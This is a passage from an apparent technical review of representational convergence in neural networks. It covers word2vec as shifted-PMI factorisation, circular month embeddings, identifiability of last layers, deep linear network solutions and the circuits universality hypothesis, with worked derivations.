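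The two studies are also less independent than they look. Bell and Sejnowski point out that their S-shaped function works like an assumption that the components are sparse, and they attribute the similar results to both methods finding what may be the sparsest possible outputs. How the images were prepared also mattered. Bell and Sejnowski's basic patterns differed from Olshausen and Field's until they ran their algorithm on Olshausen's images, which had been filtered differently. It then produced localised edges at several scales, much like Olshausen and Field's.

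### Word vectors and co-occurrence counts

In text, the simplest regularity is which words appear near each other. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures it by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}.$$

Here P(w,c) is the share of all word pairs in which word w has word c as a neighbour, P(w) is the share with w as the word, and P(c) is the share with c as the neighbour. Suppose a text yields a million pairs, with "ski" as the word in 1,000 and "December" as the neighbour in 2,000. By chance, we would expect 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 pairs with both. If there are 16, the ratio is 8 and the PMI is log 8, or 2.08. The PMI is zero for words that occur together as often as expected by chance, and negative for words that occur together less often.

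The program word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, never calculates PMI. It gives every word a vector, called an embedding, and every neighbour a vector of its own. During training, it raises the dot product of pairs that occur in the text and lowers it for k random pairs per real one. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process leads. If x is the dot product for one pair, that pair contributes

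$$\ell(x) = \#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x) + k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-x)$$

to the objective. The # signs are counts, |D| is the total number of pairs, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the dot product into a probability. The first part rewards a high x for each real pair, and the second rewards a low x for each random pair one would expect. The best x is where the slope is zero:

$$\#(w,c)\,\sigma(-x) = k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\sigma(x).$$

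Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, this gives

$$x = \log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)} - \log k = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k.$$

With k = 5, the target for "ski" and "December" is 2.08 − 1.61 = 0.47. Across the whole vocabulary, training word2vec therefore means searching for two tables of vectors whose product is the PMI table shifted by a constant. This is the clearest case for the data view, because anyone could calculate the target by counting words, before any training. Two runs on the same text with different random seeds have the same target table.

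The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for each dot product to vary freely. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, far more than any practical vector length. With 1,000 numbers per word, the trained objective was 6 to 7.4% away from its best possible value, and with 100 it was as much as 39% away. When the vectors are too short, errors on frequent pairs affect the objective more, so training fits those pairs better than rare ones.

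The counts also leave the distances between words undetermined, because they fix only the product of the word table W and the neighbour table C. As with a layer and the weights applied to it, an invertible matrix can transform one table and its inverse the other without changing the product, and some of these transformations would badly distort the distances. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, address this by analysing training runs in which W and C start as rotated copies of each other. Training then keeps the two in balance, and the distances between words follow from the counts. The geometry therefore depends partly on the starting weights here as well.

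### Why the months fall on a circle

One can then predict the shape that a group of words will form. Suppose the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, with December next to January. For illustration, let it be 6 for a month with itself, 5 for neighbours, 4 for months two apart, and so on down to 0 for months six apart. In the 12 × 12 table of these values, each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant.

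The coordinates of the months come from the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of twelve numbers that the matrix turns into the same list multiplied by a constant, the eigenvalue. Number the months j = 0 to 11 and try the list cos(30°·j), a wave that completes one cycle per year. If C(d) is the value for months d apart, multiplying row i by this list gives

$$\sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\big(30^\circ(i+d)\big) = \cos(30^\circ i)\sum_d C(d)\cos(30^\circ d) \;-\; \sin(30^\circ i)\sum_d C(d)\sin(30^\circ d).$$

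The last sum is zero, because d months ahead and d months back have the same C but opposite sines. What is left is the original list times a constant, so the cosine wave is an eigenvector. The same argument works for the sine wave, with the same eigenvalue, and for waves with n cycles per year, whose eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_n = \sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos(30^\circ n d).$$

For the invented values, this gives:

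| Cycles per year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 36 | 14.9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

The wave with zero cycles gives every month the same coordinate, so it doesn't separate them. The largest of the others is the once-a-year wave, which supplies two coordinates. Scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and then by the square root of its eigenvalue puts month j at

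$$\big(1.58\cos(30^\circ j),\; 1.58\sin(30^\circ j)\big),$$

which is a point on a circle of radius 1.58. The twelve months are evenly spaced around it in calendar order. These two coordinates hold 83% of the variation between months, and the faster waves add ripples in other dimensions.

The circulant pattern produces the waves, but the slow wave dominates only because the association weakens gradually with distance. If months co-occurred mainly with the month half a year away, a faster wave would dominate and the months would be arranged differently. The derivation does not depend on what a month is, so the same circle should appear for days of the week or any other cycle whose words co-occur in this pattern.

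### Circles in real text and in language models

Karkada and colleagues checked the assumption on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. The co-occurrence table for the months was close to circulant, and the association between two months decayed roughly exponentially with the interval between them. The months lay on a circle both in word embeddings built from these counts and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The theory predicts an open, rippled curve for the years 1700 to 2020, which don't wrap around, and the years formed such a curve in both the embeddings and Gemma's activations.

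Most departures from the predicted shapes have identifiable causes. "May" sat off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, this distortion faded through the layers when the prompt made clear that the word was a month. The curve of years had kinks at the two World Wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years. Gemma also placed years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 unusually close together, because its tokenizer splits years into digits. So a network is shaped by the statistics of the data in the form it receives, and a tokenizer can add regularities that are not in the world.

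In the experiment most useful for the question of convergence, Karkada and colleagues reset every association between two months to its chance value, then recomputed the embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The researchers explain this by the season's effect on a large part of the vocabulary. For example, "ski" goes with winter months and "beach" with summer ones, and each month's links to such words are enough to place it. In a small version of the test, ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows with the number of seasonal words, whereas the deletion changes only 144 entries in the table of word associations. This could explain why models trained on different texts agree, since a regularity spread across thousands of words will survive large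 differences in the sentences each model saw.

Researchers had found such circles in larger models before there was a theory of them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports circles for the days of the week and the months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The search used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. These networks are trained on an objective with the same two terms as Olshausen and Field's, one for reconstruction and one for sparseness.

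Engels and colleagues then asked the models questions such as which month comes four months after January. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 correctly, Mistral 7B 125, and GPT-2 only 10. GPT-2 therefore had the circle but could rarely do the arithmetic, which is easier to explain if the circle comes from the statistics of text than if the model built it to do calendar sums. The two stronger models did appear to use the circle. When the researchers moved the activations for one day of the week to another day's place on the circle in an early layer, and replaced the rest of the activations with their average, the answer shifted almost as much as when they swapped the whole layer.

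How much a model can do with the circle is still in dispute. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the weekday circle of Llama-3.1-8B in equal steps from an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Moving an activation halfway to the next day shifted the model's estimate of the time of day by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle shifted it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters after the effect of the preceding words was subtracted. These results fit the co-occurrence account well, because it gives positions only for the seven words and not for the space between them. Gupta and colleagues also cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that a model can represent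 a cycle as a circle but do its calculations some other way. Two models could therefore share the circle for statistical reasons and still compute with it differently, or not use it at all.

### Agreement on frequent words

If networks agree because each has estimated the same statistics, they should agree best where they had the most data. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, tested this on common English words. They paired language models with text embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single vector, and measured how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours each pair shared. The overlap was consistently higher for more frequent words. Disagreement was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common had about half the disagreement. The error in an average estimated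 from a random sample shrinks with sample size at the same rate.

This is good evidence that the amount of data limits agreement, but frequent and rare words also differ in other ways. For example, tokenizers usually keep common words whole and split rare ones, and different models' tokenizers split them in different places. This could cause some of the disagreement on rare words.

### Where the argument weakens

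The derivations cover the layers near a network's input and output much better than those in the middle. Both studies of natural images stop at a single layer of patterns or filters. Olshausen and Field left open whether the remaining statistics of images could explain cells at later stages of the visual system, whose responses are highly non-linear. Bell and Sejnowski called edges the first level of invariance, and said that recognising an object when it moves, turns or changes size would need methods that nobody had yet developed. Karkada and colleagues proved their results for word embeddings. The same shapes have been observed inside Gemma but not derived there, and the theory doesn't explain how the model's later layers use context to put "May" back in its place. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) value solvable simplified cases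 like this one for the intuition they provide about realistic networks, and the proofs don't reach further than that.

The middle layers also reflect statistics of the data, only more complicated ones. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn, for example, that "she" refers to Maria Lopez in one sentence and to somebody else in another. But extending the explanation to these statistics weakens it. A table of word pairs is small enough to have a definite best approximation, whereas a large body of text has so many regularities that no network can represent them all, and the data don't determine which ones to keep.

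The view also predicts that networks trained on different data will agree on the regularities their data share and diverge on the rest. Olshausen and Field's program learned stripes from striped images. A language model trained only on Australian newspapers should still place the months on a circle, because the association between months would still depend on the interval between them, but "ski" should move to the side of the circle near July. Only experiments that vary the training data can test this prediction. Agreement between image networks and language models looks like a harder case, since pixels and words have no statistics in common on the surface. Huh and colleagues answer with a version of the PMI argument in which photographs and sentences both record which things occur together in the world.

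The speech network wav2vec 2.0 is the most direct example of the difficulty. When researchers trained it further to transcribe speech, its deepest layers largely lost their resemblance to the acoustic input, even though the new task did not change the statistics of speech.

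## The view that the task fixes the representation

The deepest layers of wav2vec 2.0 changed because the network was given a new task, which suggests another explanation for convergence. Networks that must produce the same outputs from the same inputs may need the same intermediate results, whatever their design. Any program that transcribes a sentence, for example, has to work out which words were spoken.

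The explanation claims that a task can have intermediate steps that an efficient network can hardly avoid, and that the task also fixes the numbers a network uses to record the results of those steps. The mathematics gives the first claim reasonable support, but it supports the second mainly for the last layer, or when something besides the task selects one of many equally good solutions.

### Why some tasks favour stages

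Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied functions that one can build from simpler functions with few inputs. An example with eight inputs, x₁ to x₈, takes three steps:

$$u_1=a_1(x_1,x_2),\quad u_2=a_2(x_3,x_4),\quad u_3=a_3(x_5,x_6),\quad u_4=a_4(x_7,x_8),$$

$$v_1=b_1(u_1,u_2),\quad v_2=b_2(u_3,u_4),$$

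$$f=c(v_1,v_2).$$

This function can be drawn as a tree. Four functions at the bottom each combine two inputs, two more combine those results in pairs, and one at the top gives the output. The researchers call such functions compositional and compare them to the way parts make up objects and words make up sentences.

They then estimated how many units a network needs to approximate a function to within an error ε everywhere. A shallow network has a single hidden layer, in which every unit receives all n inputs. Their deep network copies the tree, with a small group of units for each two-input function. Up to constant factors, the numbers of units are

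$$N_{\text{shallow}} = \varepsilon^{-n/m}, \qquad N_{\text{deep}} = (n-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/m},$$

where m measures smoothness, as the number of times one can differentiate the function and still get values of limited size. For n = 8, m = 2 and ε = 0.1, the shallow network needs 0.1⁻⁴ = 10,000 units and the deep one 7 × 0.1⁻¹ = 70. With 16 inputs, the figures are 100 million and 150.

The shallow network needs many units because a general function of eight inputs can behave differently in every region of an eight-dimensional space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The deep network only has to approximate functions of two inputs. Each of the n − 1 functions in the tree needs ε^(−2/m) units, which is the shallow bound with n = 2. Small errors at the bottom of the tree stay under control as they pass upward, because a smooth function magnifies an error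 in its inputs by at most a constant factor.

The comparison is a little unfair to shallow networks, because the 10,000 units guarantee the accuracy for every smooth function of eight inputs, and a particular tree might need fewer. Poggio and colleagues think it natural to assume that trees are generally no easier, and they list several families of functions for which mathematicians have proved a large gap between shallow and deep networks. They also trained networks on small photographs, and those in which each unit took input from only a small neighbourhood of the previous layer clearly outperformed those in which each unit took input from the whole layer.

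A network only needs to contain the tree, not match its shape exactly, so networks of very different designs could all use it. This is the best argument for expecting a common order of stages, since no network can compute the top function efficiently before computing its inputs. But the bounds only show that an efficient network exists, not that training will find it. They also don't determine how a network represents the intermediate values. If a₁ is the sum of two inputs, one network could compute the sum and another could compute its cube, as long as the next function in the second network undoes the cubing.

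Testing whether trained networks discover the tree requires a task whose tree is known, and nobody knows the tree for photographs or English. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Wyart and colleagues, 2023) introduces an artificial task, the random hierarchy model, whose data follow a known hierarchy of rules. Researchers can therefore compare the layers of a trained network with the levels of the hierarchy.

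### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024 that networks tend to be more alike when they solve harder tasks. Among networks of a given size, they argued, many can solve an easy task but few can solve a hard one, so any two that solve the hard one are likely to be similar. They call this the contravariance principle because the variety of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder. The principle would also fit cases in which trained networks solve the same small task in different ways. But Cao and Yamins did not exactly define difficulty or the variety of solutions.

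Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, supply one version. They mostly consider neurons that replace negative inputs with zero. Such a neuron counts as used if its input crosses zero somewhere in the data and the next layer reads its output. The difficulty of a task for a layer, m(ε), is the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of the given layout can reach an error of ε. If network A reaches that error, then

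$$\text{share of A's neurons with an exact partner in B} \;\ge\; \frac{m(\varepsilon)}{d},$$

where d is the number of neurons in A's layer. For a layer of 200 neurons and a task that requires at least 150, at least 75% of A's neurons have a partner in B that carries the same quantity, possibly on a different scale. "Hard" here therefore has a technical meaning: a task is hard if it takes many neurons, however easy people find it.

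The theorem assumes that a linear map (plus a constant) turns A's activations into B's, both at this layer and at the next. The proof relies on the bend in each neuron's response where its input crosses zero. Rotating or stretching the activations cannot remove a bend. If a linear map connects the two networks both before and after the bends, the bends must occur for the same inputs, so the neurons that cause them can be paired across the networks.

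This does not explain why the layers should match linearly in the first place. A second theorem assumes a match only at a late layer and derives the match at earlier layers from it, one layer at a time. It requires a stronger assumption, that the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no neuron is redundant. It can also fail for a vanishingly small set of weights, which training would have to avoid. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable, but they leave testing both assumptions to future work.

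The minimality assumption is harder to believe. Engineers usually train networks with many more weights than the task needs, and the language models from which Lad and colleagues could delete a middle layer with little loss in performance were presumably not minimal. In transformers, individual neurons also match only inside the attention and MLP blocks. The running total passed between layers can match up to a linear map, but its individual numbers need not correspond.

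Some evidence does fit the theory. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Thobani and colleagues on image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. A linear map predicted one network's layer from another's quite well just before the nonlinear step and much less well just after it. The match recovered at the next layer. If the nonlinear steps did nothing useful, the match would not keep falling and recovering.

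### Recovering hidden variables from many tasks

Having to do many tasks at once also heavily constrains a network, and in this case we can work out mathematically what it must represent. In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) consider a world described by a list x* of D hidden variables. The network receives only t noisy measurements of x*, each passed through the same function, which can be complicated but never gives two different inputs the same output. For each of N yes-or-no tasks, the network must estimate the probability that x* lies on a particular side of a straight boundary, meaning that c·x* > b.

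The probabilities give away the variables. Let μ be the average of the measurements before scrambling and σ the size of the noise. The uncertainty in the average is σ/√t, so the correct probability for task i is

$$\hat Y_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c_i\cdot\mu - b_i}{\sigma/\sqrt{t}}\right), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad c_i\cdot\mu = b_i + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt t}\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat Y_i),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each task thus provides one linear equation for μ. If the boundaries point in enough different directions, D tasks are enough to solve for it.

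For example, suppose a fruit has two hidden variables, ripeness and size, and the tasks are to judge whether each is above zero. With σ = 0.2 and four measurements, the uncertainty in each estimate is 0.1. If the network correctly gives probabilities of 84% and 31%, the best estimate of ripeness must be about one unit of uncertainty above zero, or 0.1, and the best estimate of size about half a unit below, or −0.05. Anyone who has the two probabilities can therefore calculate both estimates.

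The noise is essential because without it the correct answers would all be 0% or 100%, which would reveal the side of each boundary but not the distance from it. With an ordinary S-shaped output function, the estimate is also approximately a linear function of the network's internal state, so a linear probe can read it out. When there are many more tasks than variables, the variables lie along perpendicular directions.

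The result holds for any scrambling function and any sufficiently varied set of tasks, so two networks could receive different kinds of measurement and perform different tasks, yet still have to encode the same variables. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that a similar mix of tasks could explain why networks converge.

They tested the theory on recurrent networks, which process measurements one at a time, and on transformers modelled on GPT-2. With two variables, they fitted a linear probe on three quarters of the possible range and tested it on the remaining quarter. It explained 96% of the variance there, compared with 97% for a probe fitted on the whole range. Performance was poor when there were fewer tasks than variables, but the transformers did almost perfectly once there were at least as many tasks as variables. The recurrent network formed a two-dimensional map of the variables only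 when it was trained with noise.

The theorem applies to networks whose probabilities are exactly right, though independent errors only make the estimate less precise. It constrains the state from which the network computes its outputs, but does not constrain earlier layers in this way. It also doesn't determine how detailed a network's representation is, because the variables it contains depend on the tasks. For example, a network that only has to judge ripeness does not need to represent size.

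### Identical outputs and the last layer

Roeder, Metz and Kingma reached a related conclusion without assuming any hidden variables. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), they consider networks that compute

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

Here f(x) is the list of activations in the last layer before the output, and g(y) is a list of weights for label y. Most image classifiers have this form, and so do language models that predict the next token, where the labels are tokens.

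Divide the probability of label a by that of label b and take the logarithm. The sum at the bottom cancels:

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(a)-g(b)\big).$$

If a second network, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities, then

$$f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big) = f(x)\cdot\big(g(a)-g(b)\big).$$

Suppose two networks each have a single neuron in the last layer and assign the same probabilities for every input. When they make a three times as likely as b, the logarithm of that ratio is 1.1. If the difference between the weights for a and b is 2 in the first network and 0.5 in the second, the neuron's activations are 0.55 and 2.2. The second network's activation is also four times the first's for any other input.

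For a layer of M neurons, one needs M pairs of labels. Put the differences between their weight lists side by side as the columns of the matrices L and L′. The M equations become

$$L'^{\top}f'(x)=L^{\top}f(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f'(x)=(L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top}f(x)=A\,f(x).$$

The matrix A doesn't depend on x, so a single invertible linear map turns one network's last layer into the other's for every input. The step requires L and L′ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. The condition needs at least M + 1 labels. GPT-2 has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 activations in its smallest version. A classifier with ten labels and 200 neurons in its last layer has too few, so its outputs fix only nine combinations of the activations.

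Such a map preserves whatever a linear probe can read, but not necessarily distances or nearest neighbours, so the theorem is compatible with some findings that seem to contradict it. Roeder and colleagues compared the four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found the last layers much more strongly correlated than three earlier ones. Usama and Chang found that agreement between language models fell in the later layers. Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation, which doesn't change under linear maps of this kind, while Usama and Chang used CKA, which does. The GPT-2 models also share training data and a tokenizer.

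### Outputs that are only close

Two separately trained networks never have identical outputs, so the theorem is useful only if nearly identical outputs imply nearly the same conclusion. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that they don't, at least by the usual measure of closeness. That measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of

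$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}$$

over the inputs. It is zero if the outputs are identical, and the standard objective for classifiers and language models reduces the KL divergence between the network's outputs and the distribution of the data.

However, the KL divergence between two networks depends little on the probabilities they give to unlikely labels. Suppose both networks give "cat" a probability of 99.98% for a photograph of a cat, but one gives 0.019% to "dog" and 0.001% to "truck", and the other does the reverse. The KL divergence for this photograph is only 0.0005. But the derivation above relies on the ratios between label probabilities, even for unlikely labels, and the ratio of "dog" to "truck" is 19 in one network and 1/19 in the other.

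The proof constructs two networks to show this. In the first, the labels' weight vectors point in different directions around a circle, and the activations for each input point towards the vector of the correct label. The second uses the same vectors but shuffles which label each one belongs to, and moves the activations accordingly. With a suitable shuffle, no linear map turns one network's activations into the other's. Lengthening the vectors makes both networks almost certain of the correct label. When the researchers lengthened them from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the networks' output distributions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the canonical correlation between their last layers never rose above 0.001.

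Something similar happens in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers whose last layer had only two neurons. In one run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) and a canonical correlation of 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not close. The example shows that networks can perform equally well with different representations, but not that trained networks with nearly identical outputs can have very different representations.

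In a later paper, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a measure of closeness that does work. Logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) before the network converts them into probabilities. If two networks' logits are close on average, their last layers are close to linear maps of each other. The KL divergence can also control the logits if no label's probability ever falls below some minimum τ, through the bound

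$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}.$$

In a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't be more than 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even extremely similar predictions then guarantee almost nothing about the representations.

Engineers usually train a small "student" network to copy a larger "teacher" by reducing the KL divergence between their output distributions. Students that instead learned to match the teacher's logits had last layers more similar to the teacher's, and linear probes could recover more of the teacher's concepts from them. So two networks can do the same task almost equally well, and how similar they are inside depends on how finely the training objective compares their outputs.

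In the 2025 experiments on artificial data, however, wider networks had closer outputs and more similar last layers. Roeder and colleagues also found that similarity grew with the amount of training data and with the width of the network, from 64 units to 8,192. The theorems about closeness allow the representations to differ, but the differences seem to be smaller in larger networks.

### One function with many hidden layers

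The output depends directly on the last layer, which limits what that layer can be. Earlier layers are much less constrained because later layers can compensate for changes in them. Exact results on this are hard to obtain for ordinary networks, so theorists often study deep linear networks, which omit the nonlinear step between layers. Simon and colleagues list these networks among deep learning's solvable settings and compare them to the harmonic oscillator in physics.

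*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every optimal solution for a linear network with one hidden layer. The network computes W₂W₁x, and its hidden activations are W₁x. Suppose the task is to return two input numbers unchanged. One solution sets both matrices to the identity. Another multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1 in the hidden layer, then reverses this at the output. Both networks return the inputs exactly, but the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each at distance 1 from the origin in the first network's hidden layer and at distances 10 and 0.1 in the second's.

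In general, a task leaves the hidden representation almost entirely unconstrained. Braun and colleagues chose a solution in which the items' hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant, and the network still answered correctly. The items belonged to a hierarchy of categories, but the similarities between their activations showed no trace of it. RSA scores between such networks vary unpredictably, even when the networks compute the same function.

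The freedom disappears if the weights must also be as small as possible. In the example, the squared weights add up to 4 in the first solution and about 200 in the second. The solutions with the smallest total differ only by rotations and reflections, so their similarity matrices are identical. Minimising the squared hidden activations plus the squared output weights also gives a unique similarity matrix, but generally a different one. For the hierarchy task, this second criterion produced a similarity matrix that mirrored the hierarchy, while minimising the squared weights produced a mixture of the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs.

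What could push a real network towards such a solution? Doing well on new data can't, because Braun and colleagues proved that networks with arbitrary hidden layers can do equally well. Noise in the inputs can't either, since its effect depends only on the overall function W₂W₁. Noise in the weights can. A random error in the output weights gets multiplied by the hidden activations, and a random error in the first layer's weights gets multiplied by the output weights. With suitably scaled noise on P training examples, the expected error is

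$$\frac{1}{2P}\Big(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+c\Big),$$

where X holds the inputs and c doesn't depend on the choice of solution. This is the second criterion, so a network that has to withstand errors in its own weights must use a representation that reflects the task.

The researchers found the same pattern in a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits. They could reshape its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. They also rescaled its neurons, duplicated some and added useless ones, all without changing the function it computes. These altered networks were as accurate as the original on clean tests but lost accuracy faster when the weights became noisy, though duplicating neurons did the least harm.

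### Training noise as a tie-breaker

The analysis of solutions leaves out how a network gets to one of them. Training usually proceeds by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the best adjustment from a small random batch of examples and takes a step of limited size. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show that this noise can be enough to single out one representation. Their starting point is an approximation from earlier work, in which SGD with step size η behaves as if it minimised

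$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2,$$

where ℓ is the error on one example and ∇ℓ the gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to every weight. Among solutions with the same error, SGD then prefers those with small gradients.

Multiplying one layer's weights by c and dividing the next layer's by c leaves the output the same but changes the gradients. If the squared gradients of the two layers were a and b, they become a/c² and bc². With a = 16 and b = 1, their total is 17 at c = 1 and reaches its minimum of 8 at c = 2, where the two are equal. Minimizing the total therefore breaks the tie between scalings that give the same output. Ziyin and Chuang apply this argument to every transformation that leaves the output unchanged, and get a pair of equations whose solution is unique up to rotation.

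The theorem concerns deep linear networks between two fixed invertible matrices, which stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks can differ in depth, width, starting weights and surrounding matrices, and can receive their inputs through different invertible transformations, as a crude model of two modalities. Every layer of one network still ends up with the same pattern of similarities as every layer of the other, up to scale. The proof uses none of the three pressures that Huh and colleagues propose (growing capacity, many tasks, a preference for simple functions).

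The result holds only under narrow conditions. The targets must be a linear function of the inputs plus noise that is independent of the inputs, and the result fails for more general targets. The two inputs must contain exactly the same information, which a photograph and its caption don't. Both networks must reach a minimum of the modified objective above, and a network that stops at a worse solution won't match. Transforming the targets differently for the two networks also breaks the match. Training without noise breaks it too, because the starting weights then influence the final representation.

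Weight decay, a common addition to the objective that penalises large weights, can also break the agreement between networks. In the analysis by Braun and colleagues, small weights made networks agree if they had the same inputs. But in Ziyin and Chuang's analysis, if two networks receive differently transformed inputs and minimise their weights, they keep traces of the transformations in every layer except the last.

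The theorem is also poorly suited to networks that process their input in stages. Under the theorem, every layer matches every other layer, even within the same network, because the middle layers only rotate what they receive. Ziyin and Chuang note that these layers do little meaningful computation and that the first and last layers do most of it. A network that tagged parts of speech in one layer and resolved pronouns in another would have to violate at least one of the theorem's conditions.

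## The universality hypothesis in interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain how trained networks compute their outputs. Some of them spent thousands of hours examining individual neurons in image classifiers and kept finding the same kinds of neurons. This led to the universality hypothesis, the claim that separately trained networks contain the same parts, connected in the same ways. This claim is more specific than one about matching neighbours or distances, and harder to test.

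### Features and circuits

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks. A feature is a function that gives one number for each input. In their account, it corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted sum of the layer's neurons, or in the simplest case a single neuron. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which are parts of the network made up of closely linked features and the weights between them. The third is universality, the claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

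*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* uses curve detectors as its main example. These are neurons in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one of these neurons, its response faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond.

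The circuit behind these curve detectors is visible in the weights. A 5 × 5 grid of weights links a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer to the full detector, and the positive weights in the grid trace out a curve. The later neuron therefore activates when the earlier ones find short pieces of curve all along that line. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation connect to it through negative weights, so they suppress it. To check this explanation, the researchers set the weights by hand to match it and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

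Olah and colleagues' other example, high-low frequency detectors, is less intuitive. These neurons respond when one side of an image region has fine detail and the other is smooth, as often happens where an object stands in front of an out-of-focus background. The researchers had not expected such neurons, so they probably did not find them just by looking for what they had in mind.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (Olah et al., 2020) reported curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers with different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). It also reported a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled photographs. The paper called this evidence anecdotal because Olah and colleagues had not yet compared networks systematically. It also explained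 that correlated neurons would not be enough evidence, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs but be different features. A proper test would first establish what the features are, then show that the same weights connect them in each network.

Both examples are also limited to early layers. Olah and colleagues argue that since everyone accepts that the first layer learns edge detectors, it would not be surprising if meaningful features recurred in later layers too. However, the statistics of small image patches are enough to explain edge detectors, and nobody has a comparable derivation for dog-head detectors.

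### Matching neurons one to one

Five years earlier, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) had tested convergence directly in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet from different random seeds, and the copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65 to 58.84%. They then ran the same photographs through all four, correlated every neuron in one network with every neuron in the same layer of another, and looked for each neuron's best match.

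| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Share with no partner correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, while others seemed to exist in only one network. Almost no neuron in the fourth layer had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5, which is a lenient threshold because two neurons at that level share only a quarter of their variance. This is a problem for Yamins and Nayebi's theory, which predicts exact counterparts for many neurons when the task is hard. Either classifying these photographs isn't hard for that layer in their technical sense, or the theorem's assumptions don't hold there.

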